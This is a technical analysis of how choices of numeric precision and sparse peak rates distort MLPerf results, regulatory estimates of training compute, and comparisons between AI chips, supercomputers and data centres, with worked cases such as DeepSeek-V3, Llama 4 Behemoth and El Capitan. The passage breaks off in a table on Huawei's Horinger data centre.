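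MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set accuracy. It doesn't count operations, so a format's high peak speed improves the result only if training finishes sooner. If rounding slows the model's learning, the extra steps add to the time. This makes MLPerf a better test of a 4-bit format than throughput alone, although its runs last only minutes and are too short to reveal problems that appear after hundreds of billions of tokens.

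The rules allow several formats, even within one run. NVIDIA made the first FP4 entries in November 2025, using NVFP4 for every language model and switching to FP8 for the last few iterations to improve accuracy. AMD followed with MXFP4 in June 2026. Its entry for a small Llama model used MXFP4 throughout, but its fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model missed the target accuracy with MXFP4 alone, so AMD finished that run in FP8. Neither company mentions 2:4 sparsity in its account of these entries, and a run that used pruning would have to meet the same accuracy target.

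NVIDIA reports that performance per Blackwell chip on the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, rose by 42% from the previous round. It credits both NVFP4 and general software improvements, so the number format alone contributed less than 42%. AMD gained 13% over its FP8 entries on the same MI355X chip for pretraining the small model and 19% for fine-tuning the large one, and these gains also include other software work. The FP4 peak is twice the FP8 peak on both companies' chips.

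Optimizing work outside the multipliers can raise training speed as much as changing the number format. In the June 2026 round, NVIDIA made training of GPT-OSS-20B, a small mixture-of-experts model, 93% faster by merging small programs on the chip and removing delays caused by the host processor. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, three months of software work raised the rate on GB300 systems from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, a 27% gain that is about the same as the smallest gain from MXFP8 on B200s. The new rate is still only a third of the chip's dense FP8 peak.

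Speedups from other sources can also be wrongly credited to a format. Wccftech reports that GB300 systems were up to 60% faster than GB200 systems in that round and attributes this to their greater NVFP4 computing power. But their dense FP4 peak is only 50% higher, which can't by itself account for a 60% gain. NVIDIA instead points to the GB300's larger memory and power budget.

Inference can gain even less from lower precision. AMD's *MXFP6 and MXFP4 Mixed Precision for Accelerating Dense LLMs* reports that using 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations instead of FP8 increased tokens per second by 2% on an 8-billion-parameter model and 8% on a 27-billion-parameter one. Pure MXFP4 was only another 2–3% faster.

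### How far the ratio of peaks overstates the gain

Dividing 1 by the speed-up gives the chip time that an average operation takes in the shorter format, relative to BF16. The B200 figure for NVFP4 is from the NVIDIA training tests mentioned earlier.

| Training comparison | Ratio of peaks | Measured speed-up | Chip time per operation, from peaks | Chip time per operation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
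| FP8 over BF16, H100 | 2 | 1.24–1.53 | 0.50 | 0.65–0.81 |
| MXFP8 over BF16, B200 | 2 | 1.28–1.37 | 0.50 | 0.73–0.78 |
| NVFP4 over BF16, B200 | 4 | 1.59 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The ratio of peak speeds overstates the speed of FP8 training by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, and of NVFP4 training by a factor of about 2.5. Bit-weighted counting has the same problem here because its weights match these peaks. An FP4 run that it counts as a quarter of a BF16 run of the same size may have occupied the chips for more than 60% as long.

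These speeds also weaken the case for 4-bit training. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter runs implied that an NVFP4 operation was worth roughly 0.6 of a 16-bit one. At 1.59 times the speed, an hour of NVFP4 training would deliver about 0.95 times the effective compute of an hour in BF16. NVFP4 probably compares better for very large models, where matrix multiplication takes up more of the training time, and with newer recipes that lose less to rounding.

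## How do wrong precision assumptions distort estimates of training compute?

Many developers don't publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders estimate it. If they know the number of active parameters and tokens, they can multiply the two by six, and the hardware doesn't matter. If they don't, they have to start from the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual formula:

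C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip, and U is the utilisation, measured as a fraction of peak. H and U both depend on the number format. If they refer to different formats, the estimate is wrong by the ratio of the two peaks. On an H100, the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, so confusing the two formats doubles or halves the estimate.

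### Why both factors need the same peak

Multiplying a utilisation by the peak it was measured against gives the chip's actual operations per second, whichever peak the developer chose. On an H100, 40% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak both come to about 400 trillion operations per second. Pairing a utilisation with the wrong peak doubles or halves the estimate, since 40% of the FP8 peak is about 800 trillion and 20% of the BF16 peak is about 200 trillion.

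Many developers train in a format shorter than BF16 but still divide by the BF16 peak when they calculate utilisation, so knowing a run's format doesn't settle which peak to use. The translation company DeepL did this when it compared FP8 and BF16 training. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always uses the BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports "BF16 MFU" (model FLOP utilisation) for FP4 runs, and explains that this measures training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. The convention makes runs in different formats easy to compare, but an "FP4 run at 40% utilisation" may have reached only 10% of a B200's FP4 peak.

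When a developer doesn't report utilisation, outsiders assume a figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a widely used database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. That range probably reflects mostly 16-bit training, so it is too high to use with an FP8 peak. In NVIDIA's tests on H100s, FP8 made training 1.24 to 1.53 times as fast, although peak throughput doubled. A run at 40% of the BF16 peak would therefore reach about 25–31% of the FP8 peak after switching to FP8.

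### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test the hardware formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model has 37 billion active parameters, and pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours. The H800 has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the H100.

1. The parameter formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
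2. The chips ran for 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip.
4. That is 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak.

Now suppose that an outsider knew only the chip-hours and that the run used FP8.

| Peak | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 35% (correct for this peak) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
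| FP8, dense | 17% (correct for this peak) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| BF16, dense | 17% (from FP8) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| BF16, dense | 40% (assumed) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, dense | 40% (assumed) | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, sparse | 40% (assumed) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Estimating DeepSeek's training compute from the FP8 peak and an ordinary guess for utilisation gives 2.3 times the right answer, even though DeepSeek did train in FP8. Using the sparse peak doubles that estimate and takes it past 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

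Measured speeds rule out the last row but not the one above it. An estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would require nearly 1,600 trillion operations per second from every chip, well above the 1,280 trillion that SemiAnalysis measured for FP8 matrix multiplications alone. The estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ requires about 790 trillion, which looks possible.

DeepSeek later published its own utilisation figures in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, which reports 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 38.9% of the BF16 peak. This is higher than 35% because it includes multiplications that the parameter formula leaves out, such as those inside attention. A second figure, 432 trillion or 43.7%, counts the whole attention matrix, although the model needs only half of it. Rates of 35%, 38.9% and 43.7% give pretraining totals of 3.3, 3.7 and 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations. These differences are much smaller than the error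 from using the wrong peak.

The published figures also agree with each other. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at the reported rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours.

*Estimation* calls an estimate unambiguous if the developer has reported the hardware, its quantity, the training time, the number format and the utilisation. DeepSeek's case shows that we also need to know which format's peak throughput the utilisation refers to. Training on H800s in FP8 at 38.9% utilisation for 2.664 million GPU-hours appears to take 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations. This is twice DeepSeek's own count because the 38.9% refers to the BF16 peak.

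### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes the pretraining of Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active parameters. Meta used FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and reached 390 trillion operations per second per GPU. If the GPUs were H100s, this was 39% of their BF16 peak or 20% of their FP8 peak. Meta called this high utilisation, which fits 39% better than 20%.

Meta also said that Llama 4's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, the parameter formula gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, that takes 37 million GPU-hours, or about 48 days on 32,000 GPUs. Someone who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% of the FP8 peak would get 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations.

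The token count is the least reliable part of this estimate, because Meta gave it for the overall data mixture while Behemoth was still in training. According to *llama 4*, a set of online notes about the models, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because of poor performance. The figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ therefore describes a full run on that data, which Meta may not have completed. The reported rate is more useful, because anyone who learns the GPU-hours can multiply them by the rate without choosing a peak throughput.

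### The Commission's Model H

The Commission's guidelines work through several examples without naming the models. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters, whose model card reports 370,000 H100-hours. The European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³

The guidelines give the result as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. They use the dense BF16 peak without identifying it, and define H only as peak theoretical performance, without naming a format or excluding sparse rates. A developer with the same chip-hours could take 1,979 trillion operations per second from a datasheet, keep the 50% utilization, and report 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

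The estimate for Model H also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 6.5 × 10²³ operations would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens. The other language models on the list trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion. Training Model H on 36 trillion tokens would have taken only 2.2 × 10²³ operations, which implies 16% utilisation. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the reported hours include other work, such as running a larger model to teach this one. The Commission's estimate is probably several times too high even with the correct peak performance.

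### Runs that mix formats

An FP8 run does some of its operations in BF16, so neither peak describes it exactly. Let f be the share of operations in FP8, H₈ the FP8 peak and H₁₆ the BF16 peak. At full speed, an average operation takes f/H₈ + (1 − f)/H₁₆ seconds. The highest possible rate for the mixture is the inverse:

blended peak = 1 / (f/H₈ + (1 − f)/H₁₆)

With 90% of operations in FP8, an H100's blended peak is 1 / (0.9/1,979 + 0.1/989), or about 1,800 trillion operations per second. If DeepSeek-V3 had this mix, its training would have reached 19% of that peak.

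Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) calculate utilisation this way in *LLMQ*, a program for training language models on consumer graphics cards. Their 7-billion-parameter model takes 39.2 billion FP8 operations and 3.9 billion BF16 operations per token, so f is 0.91. On an RTX 4090, the model trained at 4,300 tokens per second, or 185 trillion operations per second. The card's BF16 peak is 165 trillion, and the table assumes its FP8 peak is twice that.

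| Peak | Trillion operations per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 165 | 112% |
| Blended | 303 | 61% |
| FP8 | 330 | 56% |

Schultheis and Alistarh report 61% of the blended peak. Another developer could accurately report the same run as 112% of the BF16 peak. Readers can tell from a figure above 100% that the run used a shorter format than the peak assumes. Ordinary-looking figures, like DeepSeek's 38.9%, cause trouble because they lack this clue.

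Utilisation can also make a faster run look worse. In BF16, the same model trained at 2,700 tokens per second with 71% utilisation. Switching to FP8 made it 59% faster but lowered the reported utilisation to 61%, because the peak rose by more than the speed. (Schultheis and Alistarh say that FP8 could speed up this model by at most 90%, but their operation counts imply a limit of 83%.)

The blended peak is always lower than an ordinary weighted average of the two peaks. The difference is small for 90% FP8 on an H100, where the ordinary average is 1,880 trillion operations per second and the blended peak is 1,800 trillion, but it can be much larger on newer chips. Suppose a Rubin chip does 85% of its operations in FP4, at a peak of 35,000 trillion per second, and 15% in BF16, at 4,000 trillion. The ordinary average is about 30,000 trillion, but the blended peak is only 16,000 trillion, because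 the BF16 operations would take 61% of the time even at full speed. An ordinary average would be correct if the 85% were a share of the time instead of a share of the operations.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) deal with mixed formats more crudely. For chips that run several jobs at once, such as training in FP16 and inference in FP8, they recommend using the peak of the shortest format, because the chip's utilisation figure doesn't separate the jobs. They accept that this may overestimate the total. If only a fifth of an H100's operations are in FP8, for example, the blended peak is 1,100 trillion operations per second, and using the FP8 peak makes the estimate 1.8 times too high.

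### Sparse peaks and newer chips

The possible error has grown with each recent generation of chips, because the gap between the BF16 peak and the highest peak on the datasheet has widened. The table shows how many times too high an estimate is if someone multiplies a utilisation based on dense BF16 by another peak.

| Chip | Dense FP8 | Dense FP4 | Highest sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | none | 4 |
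| B200 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B300 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Rubin | 4.4 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

Peak rates that assume sparsity can mislead estimates of training compute, and this problem is not new. An earlier guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, warned that an asterisk on the A100's datasheet marks performance with sparsity. For a newer machine, a rack of 72 GB200 chips, NVIDIA lists 360 quadrillion BF16 operations per second, or 5 quadrillion per chip, but this rate also assumes sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* correctly halved the per-chip rate to 2.5 quadrillion.

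For a model that actually trains with 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on non-zero weights. They add that the hardware formula then needs the matching peak, but don't specify which one. It has to be the dense peak, even though the sparse peak would be the natural reading, because the sparse peak also counts the skipped multiplications. Utilisation must likewise be based only on the operations the chip performs.

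### How Epoch AI records precision

Epoch AI's database uses equal counting, with no adjustment for number format. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's parameters and data, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess about utilisation. When it has to estimate from hardware, it looks for the number format in the developer's paper and infers the format if the paper doesn't give it. For ImageGPT, a 2020 model, the developer reported about 2,500 days on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip, but no format. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a major company had trained the model. It then multiplied the training time by the chip's FP16 peak of 125 trillion operations per second and by an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

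MedBERT, a medical model, was trained on one V100 for a week, but its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of four.

The earlier guide's rules for guessing a model's precision are outdated. It suggested assuming FP32 for models from before 2019 and, for large models from companies, the format with the best performance, meaning FP16 or BF16. On a B300, following the second rule literally would mean choosing FP4, which has six times the peak throughput of BF16.

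For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI searched the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 to find out which formats developers used. A script extracted passages around terms such as "fp16", and GPT-4.1 assigned each model a label. This method found a format for 272 models, about a third. In a check against 194 labels assigned by hand, it got 8 wrong.

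FP16 and BF16 each spread to half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. From this pattern, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that FP8 could become standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later. NVIDIA's 4-bit training of Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026 suggests that the shifts to FP8 and 4-bit will overlap, so for several years outsiders will often have to choose between three plausible peak throughputs (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit).

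In this data, models trained in mixed precision are labeled with the shorter format. The label therefore doesn't show what share of operations ran in each format, which is needed to calculate a blended peak for a compute estimate. The data is also least complete for the models where errors matter most. Models that adopt new formats early tend to be among the largest of their year, often at or above the 90th percentile of compute, and recent high-profile models tend to come with few technical details.

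### Checking one method against the other

When training compute can be estimated from both hardware and parameter counts, a large disagreement between the two estimates can reveal a wrong peak. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68) on average. They consider this good agreement, and it is for models whose training compute spans many orders of magnitude. But a twofold precision error would hardly stand out, since the quoted spread already reaches a factor of about 2.1. Epoch AI's highest confidence rating also allows an error of up to a factor of three in either direction.

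The parameter formula also has errors, but they are usually smaller. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. If the two methods disagree by a factor close to 2, 4 or 6, the peak is the first thing to check.

Erben and colleagues instead recommend combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller one. For DeepSeek-V3, the harmonic mean of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the mistaken 7.6 × 10²⁴ is 4.6 × 10²⁴. That is still 40% too high, but it would just fit within the Commission's 30% margin of error because the margin is a share of the reported estimate, not the true total. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller estimate, so it limits the error from a peak that is too high. But it also hides the disagreement that would have revealed the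 mistake, so it makes more sense to find the cause of the disagreement before averaging.

### What a developer has to disclose

The simplest disclosure is the number of active parameters and training tokens for each stage of training. If a developer considers those too sensitive, it can publish the total chip-hours and the average number of operations per second per chip. Neither option relies on a chip's peak throughput, so a wrong precision assumption can't distort the estimate.

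A developer that prefers to publish a utilisation percentage also has to give the peak rate it divided by. The name of a format isn't enough, because "BF16 peak" could mean the dense or the sparse rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports 21% utilisation in pretraining and states the denominator as 2,250 trillion operations per second, the dense BF16 peak of a B300. It also notes that the count leaves out the multiplications inside attention, which were about 2% of the total. Leaving them out can matter more in other models, such as the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, where attention accounts for 22% of the counted operations.

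A utilisation figure has to be relative to the chip's theoretical peak, or readers need to know that it isn't. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion operations per second on H100s, and gives the utilisation as both 56% of the theoretical BF16 peak and 70% of the highest rate that large matrix multiplications reach in practice. Multiplying the theoretical peak by 70% would overstate the compute by about a quarter, even with the correct number format.

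Outsiders also need to know which part of the run a utilisation figure covers. The 21% for Beam is for steady operation, and the average over all pretraining steps was 18% because training slowed after restarts. Utilisation was 13.7% in a later stage with long documents and 7.7% in a stage with even longer ones. Applying 21% to that last stage would make its compute estimate 2.7 times too high.

Erben and colleagues list the documents that developers should keep for regulators, including cluster specifications, utilisation rates, training time and the assumptions behind the estimate. They leave the number format out of that list, although they include it in their list of what to tell regulators before training. For equal counting, the format is necessary only if the developer gives a utilisation without the peak throughput it is based on. For bit-weighted counting, a developer would also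 have to publish the share of operations in each format, as Schultheis and Alistarh do for their 7-billion-parameter model.

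## How does the choice of precision change comparisons between chips, supercomputers and countries?

Hardware comparisons often go wrong because people divide a rate in one number format by a rate in another. Depending on the formats, NVIDIA's chips became either 13 or 160 times as fast over six years, and a Google machine is either 24 times or half as powerful as the El Capitan supercomputer. Other comparisons hardly change. For example, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7–8% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in both 8-bit and 16-bit operations.

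### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) showed that the speed of individual NVIDIA chips rose about a thousandfold in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He split the gain into four factors that multiply to 1,000. His 2026 lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Blackwell. Dividing 5,000 by his other factors gives the instruction factor for Blackwell.

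| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies (pieces of silicon) per chip | none | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Number formats account for four of them and sparsity for one, so half come from changing what counts as an operation.

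Dally's chart labels its axis in INT8 operations, but the K20X figure is for FP32 and the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. The gain is much smaller on other bases:

| H100 rate | Trillion operations per second | Multiple of the K20X's FP32 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 1,005 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 502 |
| BF16, dense | 989 | 251 |
| Ordinary FP32 | 67 | 17 |

The thousandfold figure makes more sense for running models than for training them. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's account of the talk, describes the figure as a gain in AI inference, where 8-bit numbers and pruned weights are more practical.

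The factor of 16 for number formats is also questionable. In the later lecture, Dally derives it from the multiplier's energy, which falls to a quarter each time the number of bits is halved. Two halvings, from 32 bits to 8, therefore give 16. (A third should give nearly 64, but he says 32.) But in most of the complete designs discussed earlier, going from 8 bits to 4 saved only about half the energy. If each halving had doubled the speed, number formats would account for a factor of 4, and the other factors together would have to be four times as large to reach the same total.

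### From the A100 to Rubin

Between the A100 and the B200, the dense peak rose 7.2 times in BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit formats alike, so the choice of format made no difference as long as both chips used the same number of bits. Rubin changed this by adding far more low-precision hardware than 16-bit hardware. The yearly rates below assume six years between the A100 and Rubin, and the speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

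| Basis | A100 | Rubin | Gain | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, dense | 624 | 250 | 0.4 | −14% |
| BF16, dense | 312 | 4,000 | 12.8 | +53% |
| Fastest 8-bit format, dense | 624 | 17,500 | 28 | +74% |
| Fastest 4-bit format, dense | 1,248 | 35,000 | 28 | +74% |
| Fastest 4-bit format, sparse | 2,496 | 50,000 | 20 | +65% |
| BF16 dense on the A100, FP4 sparse on Rubin | 312 | 50,000 | 160 | +133% |

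The last row mixes formats, as Dally's chart does. The mixed figures make speed appear to have doubled every 10 months, but at 16 bits it doubled about every 20 months.

At 64 bits there has been no recent gain at all, since Rubin's ordinary FP64 rate is slightly below the H100's.

NVIDIA projects that training a large mixture-of-experts model will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200-generation chips. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as those chips in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8 or FP4, so the projection looks plausible only for low-precision training. Even then, part of the gain would have to come from improvements in memory, networking or software.

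Comparisons per chip also depend on how much silicon each chip contains. Rubin has two large dies where the A100 had one, so its BF16 throughput per die is only 6.4 times the A100's. SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* reported that NVIDIA planned to count each die as a GPU from Rubin onwards, which would have halved every "per GPU" figure. NVIDIA's current specifications count the two dies as one GPU.

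### Ironwood and El Capitan

When Google announced its Ironwood chip in April 2025, it rated a pod of 9,216 chips at 42.5 exaFLOPS, "more than 24x" the power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer at 1.7 exaFLOPS (*Ironwood*, 2025). Google used FP8 for its own machine and FP64 for El Capitan, as DatacenterDynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* pointed out.

Google also compared a theoretical peak with a measurement. The 42.5 exaFLOPS figure is the peak speed of one chip, 4,614 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 9,216 chips. El Capitan's 1.7 exaFLOPS was measured on a benchmark that took hours to run.

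El Capitan's AMD chips also support FP8. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* multiplied the supercomputer's 43,808 accelerators by 1.96 petaFLOPS each and got at least 85 exaFLOPS. The analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Google claims Ironwood chip is 24x faster than the worlds fastest supercomputer* (2025), put El Capitan at 87.36 exaFLOPS in FP8 and 43.68 in FP16. By his figures, El Capitan is 2.05 times as powerful as an Ironwood pod in both formats, at least on paper.

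An Ironwood pod has nearly 1.5 times El Capitan's peak FP8 performance per megawatt, an advantage Google could have advertised. The pod draws nearly 10 megawatts, while El Capitan's benchmark results imply that it draws about 30.

### Linpack and HPL-MxP

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their performance on High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a huge set of linear equations in FP64. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, requires an equally accurate answer but allows most of the calculations to be done in lower-precision formats.

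A method called iterative refinement makes this possible. Suppose you want to solve 7x = 10 with a calculator that divides to only two significant digits:

1. Dividing gives x = 1.4.
2. An accurate check shows that 7 × 1.4 is 9.8, which is 0.2 short.
3. Dividing 0.2 by 7 on the same calculator gives a correction of 0.029, so x becomes 1.429.
4. The next check shows an excess of 0.003, which gives a correction of −0.00043 and an answer of 1.42857.

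The answer is accurate even though every division was crude, because the checks were precise. HPL-MxP uses the same approach on very large matrices, where solving the equations takes far more work than checking the answer. Its score counts the operations the ordinary method would have needed, so it measures how quickly a machine gets an FP64-quality solution.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives both scores for the June 2026 list, in exaFLOPS:

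| System | Country | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | US | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | US | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | US | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

China's LineShine is the fastest of the four in FP64, where it leads El Capitan by about a fifth, and the slowest in mixed precision, where El Capitan scores more than twice as high. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, without special low-precision hardware. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine kept first place on the main list in November, with the same HPL score.

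HPL-MxP also shows that a high low-precision peak may speed up FP64 problems only modestly by comparison. El Capitan's FP8 peak is 48 times its HPL score, but using low-precision formats makes it only 9.2 times as fast at solving the equations. The largest speedup on the June list was 24.4 times, on SoftBank's CHIE-4.

### Building FP64 from shorter numbers

Iterative refinement suits problems where a program can check an answer with little computation. For matrix multiplication in general, the Ozaki scheme can produce FP64 accuracy from low-precision hardware. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), which describes a version for FP8 tensor cores, cites a 2012 paper by Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues on the underlying method.

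The scheme works like long multiplication with several digits at a time. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, split each number into two slices, 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The slices give four products:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts ten thousands and adds 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 = 936 and 34 × 56 = 1,904, which count hundreds and add 284,000
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts ones.

The exact total is 7,006,652. Leaving out the last product saves a quarter of the multiplications and changes the total by only 0.04%.

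For matrices, software splits every number in the same way, so one FP64 matrix becomes several matrices of small numbers. Tensor cores multiply pairs of these matrices, and the program scales the results and adds them at high precision. With k slices, there are k² pairs. The program can usually skip the pairs that affect only digits beyond the precision of FP64, which leaves

products = k × (k + 1) / 2

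An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, including the leading 1. An INT8 number has 7 bits besides its sign, so eight slices hold 56 bits, enough for FP64, and need 36 products. FP8 and FP4 hold fewer significant bits, so they need many more slices:

| Format | Bits per slice | Slices | Products for one FP64 multiplication | Ratio of bit lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 7 | 8 | 36 | 8 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 14 | 105 | 8 |
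| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 27 | 378 | 16 |

Bit-weighted counting treats eight 8-bit operations as equal to one 64-bit operation. But producing an FP64 result from lower-precision operations takes 36 INT8 operations or about 105 FP8 operations, plus the work of splitting the inputs and adding the partial results.

Better algorithms can lower these numbers. A newer version, Ozaki Scheme II, uses remainders instead of slices. It divides each input by several small integers, multiplies the remainders and reconstructs the full product from the results. An INT8 remainder holds at most 8 bits, and an exact sum of 4,096 FP64-length products has up to 118 bits, so about 15 multiplications are enough. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) adapts the scheme to FP8 tensor cores, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) adapts it to FP4.

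Rubin's advertised rate of 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second provides a check on the table. If the emulation uses FP8, each FP64 operation takes as long as 87.5 FP8 operations, somewhat fewer than the table's 105. INT8 emulation needs only 36 products per FP64 operation, but Rubin's INT8 hardware is so slow that it would be limited to 7 trillion FP64 operations per second.

The same exchange rates make Google's comparison fairer. At 87.5 to 105 FP8 operations per FP64 operation, an Ironwood pod would peak at 0.4 to 0.5 exaFLOPS in emulated FP64, about a quarter of El Capitan's measured score rather than 24 times that score.

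Emulation has limits. The sums must be exact, so the accumulator must be wide enough to hold them. The accumulators in DeepSeek's H800s, which DeepSeek found keep roughly 14 bits, would overflow after about 70 products of FP8 slices. If the numbers in one row of a matrix differ greatly in size, the smallest ones lose digits unless the program adds slices. The scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication, so faster low-precision multipliers would do little for programs that depend more on moving data. On HPCG, a benchmark of scientific work of this kind, LineShine reaches 22 petaFLOPS, 1% of its HPL score.

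The exchange rate between FP64 and INT8 operations also depends on the accuracy required. An FP64 operation can replace 36 INT8 operations when a program needs FP64 accuracy, but an ordinary FP64 operation replaces only one when a neural network needs just an INT8 product. So no single weight for FP64 is right for both scientific simulation and AI.

### What is an H100-equivalent?

Analysts who add up different kinds of chips often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak, in either FP8 or INT8, by that of the H100. By this measure, an Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same definition for Chinese chips.

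Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that the leading labs now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. It says that the choice of format rarely matters, since peak speed usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls. That was a good argument for the A100, H100 and B200, but it works poorly for Rubin:

| Chip | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
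| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

(The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the last column assumes that it handles 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit rate. The B200 and B300 figures use NVIDIA's rack specifications.)

NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design with 40,000 Rubin chips has the capacity of 162,000 H100s at 16 bits, or 354,000 by Epoch AI's definition. An organisation that still trains in BF16 would get less than half the capacity in Epoch AI's standard figure.

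Accepting either FP8 or INT8 is sensible, because accepting only INT8 would rate a B300 at about a tenth of an H100. But accepting either format assumes that developers can switch freely between them.

Definitions based on peak speed leave out memory and communication between chips, which often limit inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both.

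### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much precision matters when comparing Chinese and American hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation.

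One estimate, which rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, puts Horinger's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, the largest in the world, has B200 and B300 chips equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. By these estimates, Horinger has about 7% of the Memphis centre's capacity.

Making the comparison at 16-bit precision requires the 910C's BF16 rate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 300 petaFLOPS of dense BF16 for a system of 384 chips, or 781 trillion operations per second per chip. The table leaves out the 910Bs, which are a small part of the total.

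| | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One 910C, trillion operations per second | 1,504 | 781 |
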